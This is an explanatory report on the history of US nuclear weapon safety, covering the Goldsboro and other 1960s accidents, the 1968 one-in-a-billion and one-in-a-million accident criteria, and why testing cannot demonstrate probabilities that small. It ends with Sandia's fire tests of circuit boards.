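# Nuclear weapon safety to one in a billion: how design stands in for testing, and whether learned components could be assured the same way

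## How a nuclear weapon could go off by accident

Nuclear weapon safety aims to keep a nuclear weapon from exploding when nobody has ordered it to. Three national laboratories do most of this work in the United States. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive, while Sandia designs the electrical and mechanical parts around it and is responsible for the safety of the whole weapon. Since 1968 the government has required that the chance of accidental detonation be no greater than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary conditions, and one in a million per accident. Nobody can run a billion trials, so the laboratories use the weapon's design to argue that it meets these limits. This kind of argument grew out of a series of accidents in the 1960s, and whether it could cover a weapon with machine-learned parts depends on how it works.

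### What has to happen for a nuclear yield

A weapon's yield is the energy its nuclear reactions release, expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), a nuclear weapon contains detonators, chemical high explosive and special nuclear material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), with arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems to control them.

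In an implosion weapon, the usual kind, high explosive surrounds a core of nuclear material. The weapon first needs electrical power, typically from batteries or a generator inside the case. Then it has to arm, which closes switches that are normally open and lets power reach the firing circuit. A fuze, which may be a timer, a pressure sensor or an impact switch, sends the firing signal at the chosen moment. The firing circuit releases its stored energy into the detonators, which set off the explosive at many points almost simultaneously. The blast squeezes the core until a runaway chain reaction begins. In a hydrogen bomb, this first explosion sets off a second, much larger one.

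An accident can start this sequence at either of two stages. A crash or a fire can set off the high explosive directly, most likely at a single point, which squeezes the core unevenly. A well-designed core then gives almost no nuclear yield, although the blast can scatter plutonium over a wide area. Stray power or a mistaken signal can also drive the arming and firing system, in which case the weapon goes through the same steps as in war and produces its full yield.

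Adding switches reduces the electrical danger, but each one can also make the weapon fail when it is needed. The Sandia engineer Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, calls this the "Always/Never" problem, because a weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise. If a switch sticks open one time in a thousand when the crew wants it closed, two such switches in a row will produce a dud about twice as often as one. In the late 1950s, Sandia engineers proposed an extra switch for ballistic missile warheads. It would close only in the conditions of a real launch, and the Army objected that it would hurt reliability. Sandia called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a history by the retired Sandia safety engineer William Stevens that the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George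 Washington University, obtained and summarised.

The demand that a nuclear weapon always work when used came before the demand that it never go off by accident. Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the country had enough fissile material in the 1940s for only a few weapons, so each one had to work. Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses and duplicated components to get there. Accidental detonation in peacetime was hardly a concern because the core was kept apart from the rest of the weapon.

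### Removable cores and sealed cores

Early weapons travelled without their nuclear material inside. The core, or "capsule", sat in a separate container called a birdcage, and in most designs somebody inserted it by hand in the bomb bay during the flight to the target. Until then the weapon could explode only as a large conventional bomb. Stevens describes this control as "absolute not probabilistic" because, short of a deliberate unauthorised act, no sequence of events could produce a nuclear yield. In the first recorded American accident, in February 1950, a B-36 bomber developed mechanical trouble over British Columbia, and the crew jettisoned the weapon over the Pacific and bailed out. There was no risk of a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not in the weapon.

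The main problem with separation was readiness. Plummer and Greenwood explain that as fear of a surprise attack grew, there was no longer time to assemble weapons before use. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, adds that handling capsules exposed workers to radiation, that the material was hard to track, and that nobody could realistically insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. So in the late 1950s the laboratories moved to the sealed-pit weapon, in which the factory permanently builds the core (the "pit") into the high explosive.

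From then on, a weapon in storage or aboard an aircraft held everything it needed for a nuclear explosion, and only its switches and circuits prevented one. In 1958 documents that appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer briefing President Eisenhower said that it "approaches zero". A 1959 Sandia study, however, described safety in a stockpile that had to be ready for use as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

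The most important of the new barriers on bombs was the ready/safe switch, which a small electric motor turned when the crew sent it power from the cockpit. Bombs also had environmental sensing devices, which closed when they met the conditions of a real delivery, such as a certain air pressure or acceleration. Plummer and Greenwood of Sandia later found that the safety case for this hardware rested partly on guesses about how it would fail. Engineers assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short to ground would disable the weapon. Analysts then built large probability tables on them. Some of the assumptions had no technical basis, and a short to ground might instead cause further damage that nobody could predict.

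### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air around the clock, and carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. Both bombs fell from the aircraft at between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. Five of the eight crew members survived.

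The first bomb came down much as if the crew had dropped it on a target. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, reproduces the sequence from a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie. A pin kept the bomb's internal generator from starting. It would come out only with a horizontal pull, which a simple fall should not supply, but the crew could pull it from the cockpit with a lanyard. As the aircraft twisted apart, the weapons bay distorted and pulled out the pin. The bomb then fell from the bay, which drew out a cable and started the generator, giving the bomb its own power. The pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, the timer ran, the batteries activated, and when the bomb hit the ground its crush switch delivered the firing signal. The signal got no further because the ready/safe switch was still in the "safe" position.

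The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery and the bomb was much further from detonating. But Sandia analysts who examined its switch in February 1961 found that the shock of impact had turned the indicator drum to "armed". The shock had also damaged the electrical contacts that the bomb needed to fire. Brodie wrote that the high explosive detonated on impact, whereas the Defense Department's official summary records no explosion. The official version is probably right, as it is hard to see how analysts could have read the position of a switch that had been next to a detonation. A part of one bomb containing uranium sank too deep in waterlogged farmland to recover, and the Air Force bought an easement that restricts digging there.

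The lanyards were a known weakness, and a modification to remove them was in progress when the B-52 crashed. Stevens recalls that the Air Force then withdrew this type of bomb from deployment until the change was complete. He adds that, to his knowledge, the weapons community had no procedure for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons on time.

The best-known judgement on the accident is a memo written eight years later, in October 1969, by Parker Jones, who supervised the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia. In *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*, Jones corrected several errors in a popular account of the crash, including an exaggerated yield, but upheld its main claim. By his count, the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only one simple low-voltage switch "stood between the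 United States and a major catastrophe". Jones also thought it credible that an aircraft breaking up could short a wire and operate that switch too. The Guardian published the memo in September 2013 alongside a new book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (2013), Michael Maggelet, who runs a blog on nuclear weapons accidents, rejects Jones's "one step away" reading. Maggelet argues that two crew members had to apply aircraft power to the weapon deliberately before the switch could turn to "arm", and nobody had done so. That is a fair description of how the switch should work, but a Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes mentions some thirty incidents in which ready/safe switches had operated inadvertently. Weaver reports that aircraft had flown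 with the switch already enabled because of shorted wires or human error. On the second bomb, the impact turned the drum without any action by the crew. According to the film, the Goldsboro weapons did not have the fault behind the earlier incidents. The last barrier was real and it held, but it was of a type that had failed repeatedly elsewhere, and nobody can say precisely how likely it was to hold that night. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in January 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance".

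At Goldsboro, several barriers that looked separate on paper all responded to the same event, a bomb falling out of an aircraft, and they would have responded the same way in an attack. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, gives as one of Sandia's main lessons that an accident may mimic the conditions of flight. If a weapon's surroundings cannot show whether somebody means to use it, that information has to come from something else, which is why Sandia later developed coded signals and strong links (switches that only such a signal can operate).

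### Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule

On 8 December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing on an icy runway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana when the jet blast of the aircraft ahead helped push it off the edge. It hit a concrete electrical manhole box and caught fire. Parts of the weapons burned, and the contamination stayed close to the wreck. Wolfgang notes that the designers had not anticipated severe cold followed by intense heat, and concludes that safety requires a systematic approach because designing for a list of particular conditions will always leave some out. Donnell goes further, arguing that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can occur together or in the worst possible order. Weapon developers seem to have taken some time to absorb this lesson. Stevens recalls no particular concern among those at Sandia after Bunker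 Hill about how their hardware behaved in accidents.

The other danger of the sealed core is that an accident can scatter radioactive material even without a nuclear yield. This happened at Palomares, Spain, on 17 January 1966, when a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker and both aircraft crashed. The high explosive in two of the weapons detonated when they hit the ground, and the United States shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation home for storage. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran weapons production, had warned in 1958 that a crash with sealed-core weapons could spread plutonium well beyond the blast and might force an evacuation.

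The third accident happened on 21 January 1968, when a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland and fire destroyed all four of its weapons. The clean-up removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule accidents had all happened on airborne alert flights, which ended for good the day after the Thule crash. Ending the flights did not make weapons in storage, in transport or on aircraft waiting on the ground any safer, and in March the Pentagon set the numerical limits on accidental detonation.

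### The official count, and some definitions

The Defense Department counts 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear yield. The count covers fires and explosions, the loss or jettisoning of a weapon, and any hazard to the public. It also includes a number of accidents that could not have produced a nuclear yield, from the years when the capsule of fissile material was kept out of the weapon until needed. How far this record can reassure us about the next accident is a statistical question, best treated with the limits of testing.

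Engineers use the term "surety" for the safety, security and use control of nuclear weapons taken together; the Defense Department also includes reliability. Safety here means preventing an accidental nuclear detonation. Security means keeping a weapon from anyone who should not have it, and use control means preventing such a person from setting it off. Stevens argues that the risk of unauthorised use cannot be meaningfully defined as a probability, because it depends on who is trying and how. The government has specified a numerical probability only for accidental detonation.

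Those numbers depend on a distinction between normal and abnormal environments. A normal environment is any condition that planners expect a weapon to meet in storage, transport and operation, and the weapon must stay fully reliable in it. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire, a crash, a lightning strike or submersion in water, the weapon need not work afterwards but must stay safe. An official document for each weapon, the stockpile-to-target sequence, describes both kinds of environment. The distinction eases the always/never problem somewhat, because in an abnormal environment the designer may give up "always" and let the weapon be ruined. Some cases have features of both environments. The first Goldsboro bomb fell in an accident, but the air pressure and the pull of the parachute during its fall were much like those in an ordinary delivery.

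## What the criteria demand: one in a billion of what?

American military planners first tried to decide how safe a nuclear weapon should be by comparing accidents with natural disasters. In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments assigned each major disaster of the previous fifty years an equivalent nuclear yield, based on the deaths and property damage it had caused. It then plotted how often the country suffered a disaster of each size. Because the country had survived these disasters, the office inferred that the country could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

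The study's figures appear in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the agency that handled nuclear weapons for all the services. The Army proposed the disaster rate itself for wartime and about a tenth of it for peacetime. The peacetime column is hard to read in the scanned original, but Martin Hellman of Stanford University transcribed it in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The last column below restates each rate as an average interval.

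| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidental explosions per year | One every |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Added together, the six rates allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every seventeen years, most likely a small one.

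Hellman suspects sloppy work behind the table, but his calculation mistakes the peacetime column for the disaster rate itself, when the column is a tenth of that rate. He reasons that if natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, a rate of one in 100,000 years for the largest bombs implies that one such explosion would kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time. With the correct rate, the implied toll is about 5 million, which is less absurd for a bomb of more than ten megatons. The comparison with natural disasters is the weaker point, as the officers behind the 1957 report recognized. They expected the public to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable and to blame a nuclear accident on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. They also worried that the government might mistake an accident for an enemy attack and retaliate.

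### From a national rate to a limit for each weapon

Designers need a limit for each weapon, so the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project derived one from the acceptable national accident rate. Its officers multiplied the acceptable yearly rate by the weapon's life in the stockpile, which they took as ten years, and divided by the number of weapons of that size. For bombs of more than 10 megatons, the acceptable rate was 0.00001 a year. If there were 1,000 such bombs (an invented number, since the censors removed the real ones), the limit would be 0.00001 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or one in ten million per bomb over its life. The officers recommended one in ten million as the goal for all weapons and all causes, including human error and sabotage.

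They would relax this goal if it led to a weapon that the services could not use. The limit would then be one in 50,000 for weapons of more than 10 kilotons that were ready for use, for example aboard a bomber before the drop sequence began, and one in 10,000 for smaller ones. They calculated that these limits gave only a 78 per cent assurance that no weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons would go off by accident in ten years. They justified the risk by the need to keep the ability to retaliate. The command published the report only to encourage discussion and did not endorse its conclusions.

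The officers also had to decide which causes of an accident the laboratories should answer for. They guessed that human error caused about ten times as many premature detonations as random component failure, but admitted that they had little information about human error. They also thought it unfair to hold designers responsible for causes they could not control. So they recommended that the requirement for a warhead cover only component failure, at a tenth of the total. The 1968 criteria kept this restriction, although by the officers' estimate it left out most of the danger.

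### A probability without a unit

The requirements then in force were inconsistent. The officers surveyed the "military characteristics" of recent weapons, the documents in which the Defense Department tells the laboratories what a weapon must do. The limit for a warhead in storage ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a million, with no explanation of the difference. Some documents excluded human error, and at least one also excluded fire. They also differed in how they divided a weapon's life into stages.

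The 1957 report stated its limits per weapon and per stockpile life, but a decade later the military characteristics omitted this unit. Stevens gives the requirement for the W66, a warhead for an antiballistic missile, as typical. It limited the probability of a premature detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and checks before firing, but did not specify whether this applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime. Weaver adds that some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation assuming an accident had already happened, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident. If a weapon has a one in a thousand chance of an accident, the two methods give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand for the same hardware.

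Carl Walske took up the problem in 1967 as chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on weapons. He was concerned about how a politician might read the requirement. If one in a million applied to each weapon in a stockpile of about 10,000, the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere would be about one in 100. In Stevens's account, nobody in authority could have accepted that.

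When Walske consulted Sandia's engineers, he learned that their one in a million was the chance of a detonation for a single weapon in a single accident. He suggested that the requirement cover everyday operations as well as accidents, and they settled on one in a billion for the lower, everyday figure. Over 10,000 weapons this gave a chance of one in 100,000, which Stevens describes as "probably an acceptable level of risk". The one in a billion therefore came from the size of the stockpile and a judgement about what the public would tolerate, not from measurements of the hardware.

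That final figure of one in 100,000 equals the Army's 1955 rate for the largest bombs, but the Army's figure was per year and Walske's covered the whole life of the stockpile.

### The letter of 14 March 1968

Walske sent the new standards to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968, with one version for bombs and another for missile warheads. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints the text. Both versions limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation, and each phrase affects what the limit covers.

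To count, a detonation must be "due to" the malfunction of components in the bomb or warhead. This follows 1950s practice and makes the laboratories responsible for how the hardware behaves, not for the mistakes of the people who handle it.

To count toward the limit, a detonation must also occur without any input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring and control. An aircraft sends a bomb routine electrical signals to check its condition, and these must not set it off. The limit does not cover a detonation caused by a deliberate signal to arm the weapon, whoever sends it.

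The limits apply to a bomb until it receives the pre-arm signal, the first deliberate step in arming it. They apply to a missile warhead until launch, whether or not the warhead is attached to the missile.

Within these conditions there are two numbers:

- In the normal environments that the stockpile-to-target sequence describes, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
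- In the abnormal environments that it describes, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per exposure or accident.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a weapon's whole life. If a billion weapons each went through a full life of ordinary storage, transport and operation, the criterion would allow an average of one accidental detonation among them. The limit is the same however long the life is, so a weapon that serves for thirty years is allowed only a third of the yearly risk of one that serves for ten. The one-in-a-million limit is a conditional probability that applies to weapons already in an accident, as in Weaver's title, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

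Walske told the Commission that, from informal talks with laboratory staff, he did not expect the standards to add to the time or cost of developing a weapon. People at the time evidently saw them as a clearer statement of what the laboratories were already doing. Within a few years, Sandia's own tests of components undermined that confidence. Stevens writes that senior people at Sandia discussed at length in 1968 what the criteria meant and whether they were desirable, and that no record survives of what they concluded. Around 1970 he and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to attach probability estimates to their safety analyses. He was disenchanted with the tiny numbers Defense Department contractors were producing, which he considered unsupportable, and this was a main reason he looked for a different way to design for safety.

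### What the limits leave out

The criteria's largest omission is a limit on the number of accidents. The criterion for abnormal environments applies only once a weapon is in a fire or a crash. The military controls how often that happens through how it handles and deploys weapons, as it did when it ended airborne alert in 1968. The House panel observed in 1990 that no accident with an American weapon had scattered plutonium since then.

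The limits also do not cover deliberate misuse. If someone sends the correct signals without authority, no component has malfunctioned, so the one-in-a-billion limit does not apply to what follows.

The limits are much looser after the pre-arm signal or launch, when somebody has decided to use the weapon and the designer has to worry more about a dud. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996), a missile warhead may have a one in 10,000 chance of detonating prematurely between launch and its final arming signal, with stricter limits if the mission calls for them. For a bomb, the chance of a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft must not exceed one in 1,000, a limit that mainly protects the crew. The 1957 survey found that the services had already accepted this figure for bombs after the start of the drop sequence,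 so it predates Walske's letter.

The limits do not cover the spread of plutonium either. Around 1969 Stevens set up a small task group to find a level of plutonium risk that the public might accept. He was interested in a weapon designed to blow up its own high explosive in a severe accident or during a theft, which would prevent a nuclear explosion but cause contamination. The group concluded that the goal would have to be so strict that designers could not work to it. Deliberate unauthorised acts proved especially difficult, and the work stopped. In 1990 the House panel reported that there was still no numerical standard for plutonium dispersal.

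One-point safety has its own numerical criterion, but it covers only high explosive that goes off from a single point. Donnell mentions that, as of 2011, nobody had developed a design requirement for an accident that sets the explosive off at several points, although designers had to evaluate the possibility and its consequences.

### Positive measures

Alongside the numbers, both departments have standards that contain no probabilities. The Defense Department's 1996 manual requires "positive measures" to:

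1. prevent weapons that are in accidents, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
2. prevent deliberate arming, launching or release, except under emergency war orders or the direction of a competent authority;
3. prevent inadvertent arming, launching or release in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. ensure adequate security.

Under the department's 1984 definition, a positive measure is a design feature, safety device or procedure whose sole or main purpose is nuclear safety. The Energy Department, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, has similar standards, and its definition explicitly includes operating rules, tools and physical restraints. In 1990 it added a fifth standard, requiring positive measures against the dispersal of plutonium. According to Donnell, this standard was later extended to cover the detonation or burning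 of the high explosive.

These standards cover deliberate acts, security and plutonium, which the numerical criteria leave out, but they are vaguer. The Energy Department's 1990 order defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility, not as absolute assurance. The Defense Department's 1984 directive asked for the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", which allows military needs to outweigh safety. A designer can show that a positive measure exists by pointing to a switch or a rule, but to meet the numerical criteria, the designer must also show that the measure is good enough to meet the required number.

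The numbers do not automatically apply to weapons already in service. They become binding when they are written into a particular weapon's military characteristics, which the departments negotiate during its development. In 1990 the House panel found that many older weapons did not meet the design criteria of the day. The services had kept them because they expected new ones, and the budget had favoured building new weapons over modifying old ones.

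### How the wording has changed

The two numbers have not changed since 1968. The 2020 edition of the Nuclear Matters Handbook, the Defense Department's public guide to the nuclear stockpile, gives the criteria in its chapter *Nuclear Surety*. It names Directive 3150.02 as the Defense Department's governing policy and Order 452.1E as the Energy Department's. In normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives the "enabling input signals" and the arming signal must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime. In abnormal environments, the probability of one before the weapon receives the enabling signals must not exceed one in a million "per credible nuclear weapon accident or exposure". Donnell quotes the same text from the Energy Department in 2011.

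The phrase about component malfunctions in Walske's 1968 letter is gone, so on a plain reading the limit now covers a premature detonation from any cause before the enabling signals arrive, including a technician's mistake. The word "credible" is new in the numerical limit, though it had long been part of the qualitative standards. Somebody has to decide which accidents are credible, and an accident that nobody thought credible would fall outside the limit. Walske's letter was similarly restricted to the environments in the stockpile-to-target sequence.

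The boundary between normal and abnormal also matters because it determines which limit applies. The handbook's example of a normal shock is a container falling up to two inches. A weapon that falls further has presumably had an accident, and the looser limit of one in a million applies from then on.

### Multiplying the limits

Walske's multiplication can be repeated for the present stockpile, which holds a little under 4,000 warheads. With 4,000 as a round number, if every weapon only just meets the limit for normal environments, the chance that any of them ever detonates by accident in ordinary service is 4,000 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250,000. If the weapons serve for thirty years, that is about one in 7.5 million per year.

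The same multiplication with the limit for abnormal environments gives 4,000 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250. This would be the risk if every weapon in the stockpile had one accident, which is not going to happen. The one in a million has to be multiplied by the number of weapons that actually have accidents:

*permitted risk = (weapons × 10⁻⁹) + (weapons exposed to accidents × 10⁻⁶)*

The official count of 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 gives a rough idea of the second term. If each accident involved one weapon, the term would be 32 in a million, or about one in 31,000. But Goldsboro, Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule involved fifteen weapons in total. If the other 28 accidents involved one weapon each, there were 43 exposures, and the term rises to about one in 23,000.

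This is the risk that the criteria would permit if modern weapons went through the same accidents. The risk at the time was different, because most of the weapons involved predated the criteria, some travelled without their cores, and the ready/safe switch at Goldsboro was certainly not known to be good to one in a million. The products are also ceilings rather than estimates. As estimates, they would be too high if the weapons are much safer than the limits require, and too low if an undiscovered flaw affects a whole type of weapon.

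In the formula, the permitted risk depends heavily on the number of accidents. One crash involving four weapons, as at Thule, would account for as much of that risk as the ordinary service of all 4,000 weapons over their entire lives.

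## Why testing cannot show probabilities this small

The most direct way to check a limit of one in a million per accident would be to put weapons through accidents and count the nuclear explosions, but this would take more weapons than any country has ever built.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of a nuclear detonation in an accident. It comes through one test safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* separate tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers usually want enough tests that a dangerous weapon would pass all of them by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time. So they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

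*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

If *n* tests produce no detonation, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability of detonation per test is no higher than *p*, meaning that if it were higher, *n* tests without a detonation would happen less than one time in twenty. When *p* is small, this claim requires about 3 ÷ *p* tests.

| Probability to demonstrate | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
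|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

These are the best cases, because they assume that no test ends in a detonation. A single detonation would raise the number of tests needed to show a probability of one in a million from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

The one-in-a-billion limit covers a weapon's whole life, so each trial would have to last that long. If all of the roughly 4,000 American warheads served for thirty years without an accidental detonation, that record would support only a claim that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,300 per weapon lifetime.

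Wolfgang estimates that verifying a failure probability of one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons. By the formula, even that is too few, since testing 100,000 parts without a failure supports a bound of only one in 33,000. Designers therefore combine several barriers, each of which needs a failure probability of only about one in a thousand. This works only if the barriers fail independently.

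### What 32 accidents without a yield can show

The same formula also gives the highest probability of failure consistent with a record of no failures. After *n* trials, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95 per cent confidence. For the 32 official accidents, it is about 9 per cent per accident, roughly 90,000 times the limit of one in a million. At the 1950 to 1980 rate of about one accident a year, the United States would need almost three million years of accidents without a nuclear yield to show that its weapons meet the limit.

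The 9 per cent bound is too low, because the 32 accidents were not comparable trials. Those in which the capsule was outside the weapon could not have produced a nuclear yield, so they are not evidence that the switches worked. If only half of the 32 could have produced one, the bound would rise to 17 per cent. Counting weapons instead of accidents would give more trials but violate the formula's assumption that trials are independent, since the four bombs at Thule, for example, went through the same crash and fire.

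The record for fires alone gives a similar result. According to Schlosser's book, 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire in accidents by the late 1960s without a nuclear detonation. That supports an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of a nuclear detonation per fire.

Stevens recalls that in late 1969 his Sandia colleague Carl Carlson used the history of weapon operations to estimate the risk of a nuclear detonation. Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore site, proposed estimating safety from the results of routine tests on stockpiled components. Those tests could measure how often a switch sticks in ordinary use, but not how it behaves in burning jet fuel. Weaver explains that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistically significant conclusion. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who after the Challenger disaster compared reassurance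 from past success to the comfort of surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

### The same arithmetic for software

Aviation engineers have the same problem with the programs that fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A program at that limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so one copy would have to be tested for more than 1.1 million years before a failure could be expected. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

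Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, but this also needed far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write versions of the program and combine the outputs by voting, which makes failure very unlikely if the versions fail independently. But to show that two versions almost never fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for about as long as a single program.

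Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for *t* hours without a failure, they should put the chance that it will run for another *x* hours without one at *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer can claim more only if they have good reasons, from outside the test, to trust the program.

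Later work has tried to quantify those reasons. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experimental check on a theory that starts from the assessors' confidence that a program contains no faults. That confidence could come from the development process. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software.

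Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. In the worst case, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is about 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an observer with no prior opinion. The chance of another 9,000 hours without failure is about 93 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for that observer.

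This is a large improvement, but it does not reach one in a billion. Over a further period as long as the test, the chance of failure could be as high as about a quarter of the assessors' remaining doubt that the program is free of faults. To bring it below one in a billion, they would have to put the chance that the program contains a fault at no more than about four in a billion. It is hard to see how a list of development objectives could justify that. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British Ministry of Defence, methods for quantifying software reliability will not suit every program and so are unlikely to become mandatory in a standard. Where they do suit, they help in managing the risks of the whole system.

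Computers can now run some programs billions of times, which makes it easier to run enough tests. But the test inputs must also occur in the same proportions as in real use, and someone has to be able to tell whether each output is right. The calculations also usually assume that the tests are independent of one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to avoid that assumption.

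### Nobody can list the accidents

The mix of test conditions is a bigger problem for weapons than for software. In the formula, *p* is an average over the accidents that weapons will have, so the tests would have to include each kind of accident in the right proportion, and nobody knows the proportions. Burning three million weapons in identical fires would show very little about how they would behave in a crash followed by a lightning strike.

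*Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972), a working paper from the safety group at Sandia Laboratories, lists fire, crushing, severe shock, lightning, flooding and flying fragments among the conditions that weapon requirements had recently begun to include. It describes how difficult it is to define any of them precisely, and how much testing and analysis a designer might need for each set of conditions. If a weapon could meet all six in any order, each at one of only five levels of severity, more than 11 million different accidents would be possible.

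Donnell concludes that it is "impossible to test-in safety", partly because destructive tests in the specified accident conditions are prohibitively expensive and the facilities to run them do not exist. A larger budget might solve those problems, but Donnell also argues that no number of tests would be enough, because the possible accidents are too uncertain.

Donnell also notes that checking whether a finished part can withstand an accident often destroys it, so the parts that pass such a test are not the ones in the stockpile. Designers therefore have to build the safety in beforehand. According to Weaver, the laboratories still use tests to calibrate computer models of fires and impacts, and to explore conditions that the models handle badly.

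Probabilities this small are also hard to establish by calculation. In the late 1960s, defence contractors were drawing up fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to a detonation, and calculating probabilities as low as one in a hundred billion. Stevens considered these figures unsupportable, and his staff tried to find out how hard it would be to trace every way an electrical system could become unsafe. To avoid using a classified circuit, they drew the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, with switches similar to those in early nuclear weapons, and named the exercise Project HOTPOINT. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested that there were more failure paths than anyone could practically examine.

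### The burned boards

Sandia set up its nuclear safety department in 1968, with Stevens in charge. Over the next few years, a group under the engineer Stan Spray worked with Sandia's materials specialists to subject weapon parts to heat, fire and crushing. Their early goal, which Stevens later called naive, was to produce a handbook in which designers could look up how a component behaves in an accident, like the existing handbooks for ordinary conditions. The group spent about two years on bare materials, such as the plastic coating on copper wire, before turning to circuit boards sealed in protective plastic.

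By early 1972 the results contradicted much of what electrical engineers took for granted. The plastics that insulate a circuit char and begin to conduct electricity when they get hot enough. Every combination of circuit board and sealing plastic that the group tested did this within some range of temperature and heating time. A circuit diagram shows which parts of a weapon are connected, but after a fire it might no longer be accurate. Schlosser adds that melted solder, which designers expected to break a circuit, could flow back and reconnect it. Weaver describes other failures, in which wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched and an impact or a stray signal forced switches closed.

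The group also found the problem in a new weapon. In one test, a simulated fault sent a very high current through the ground circuit of a board from the W72, the warhead for the Walleye glide bomb. The current charred the board and spattered metal across it, connecting circuits that the designers had kept separate. About five of the warheads had already left the factory for the stockpile. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall the ones that had shipped, and engineers added fuses to limit the current.

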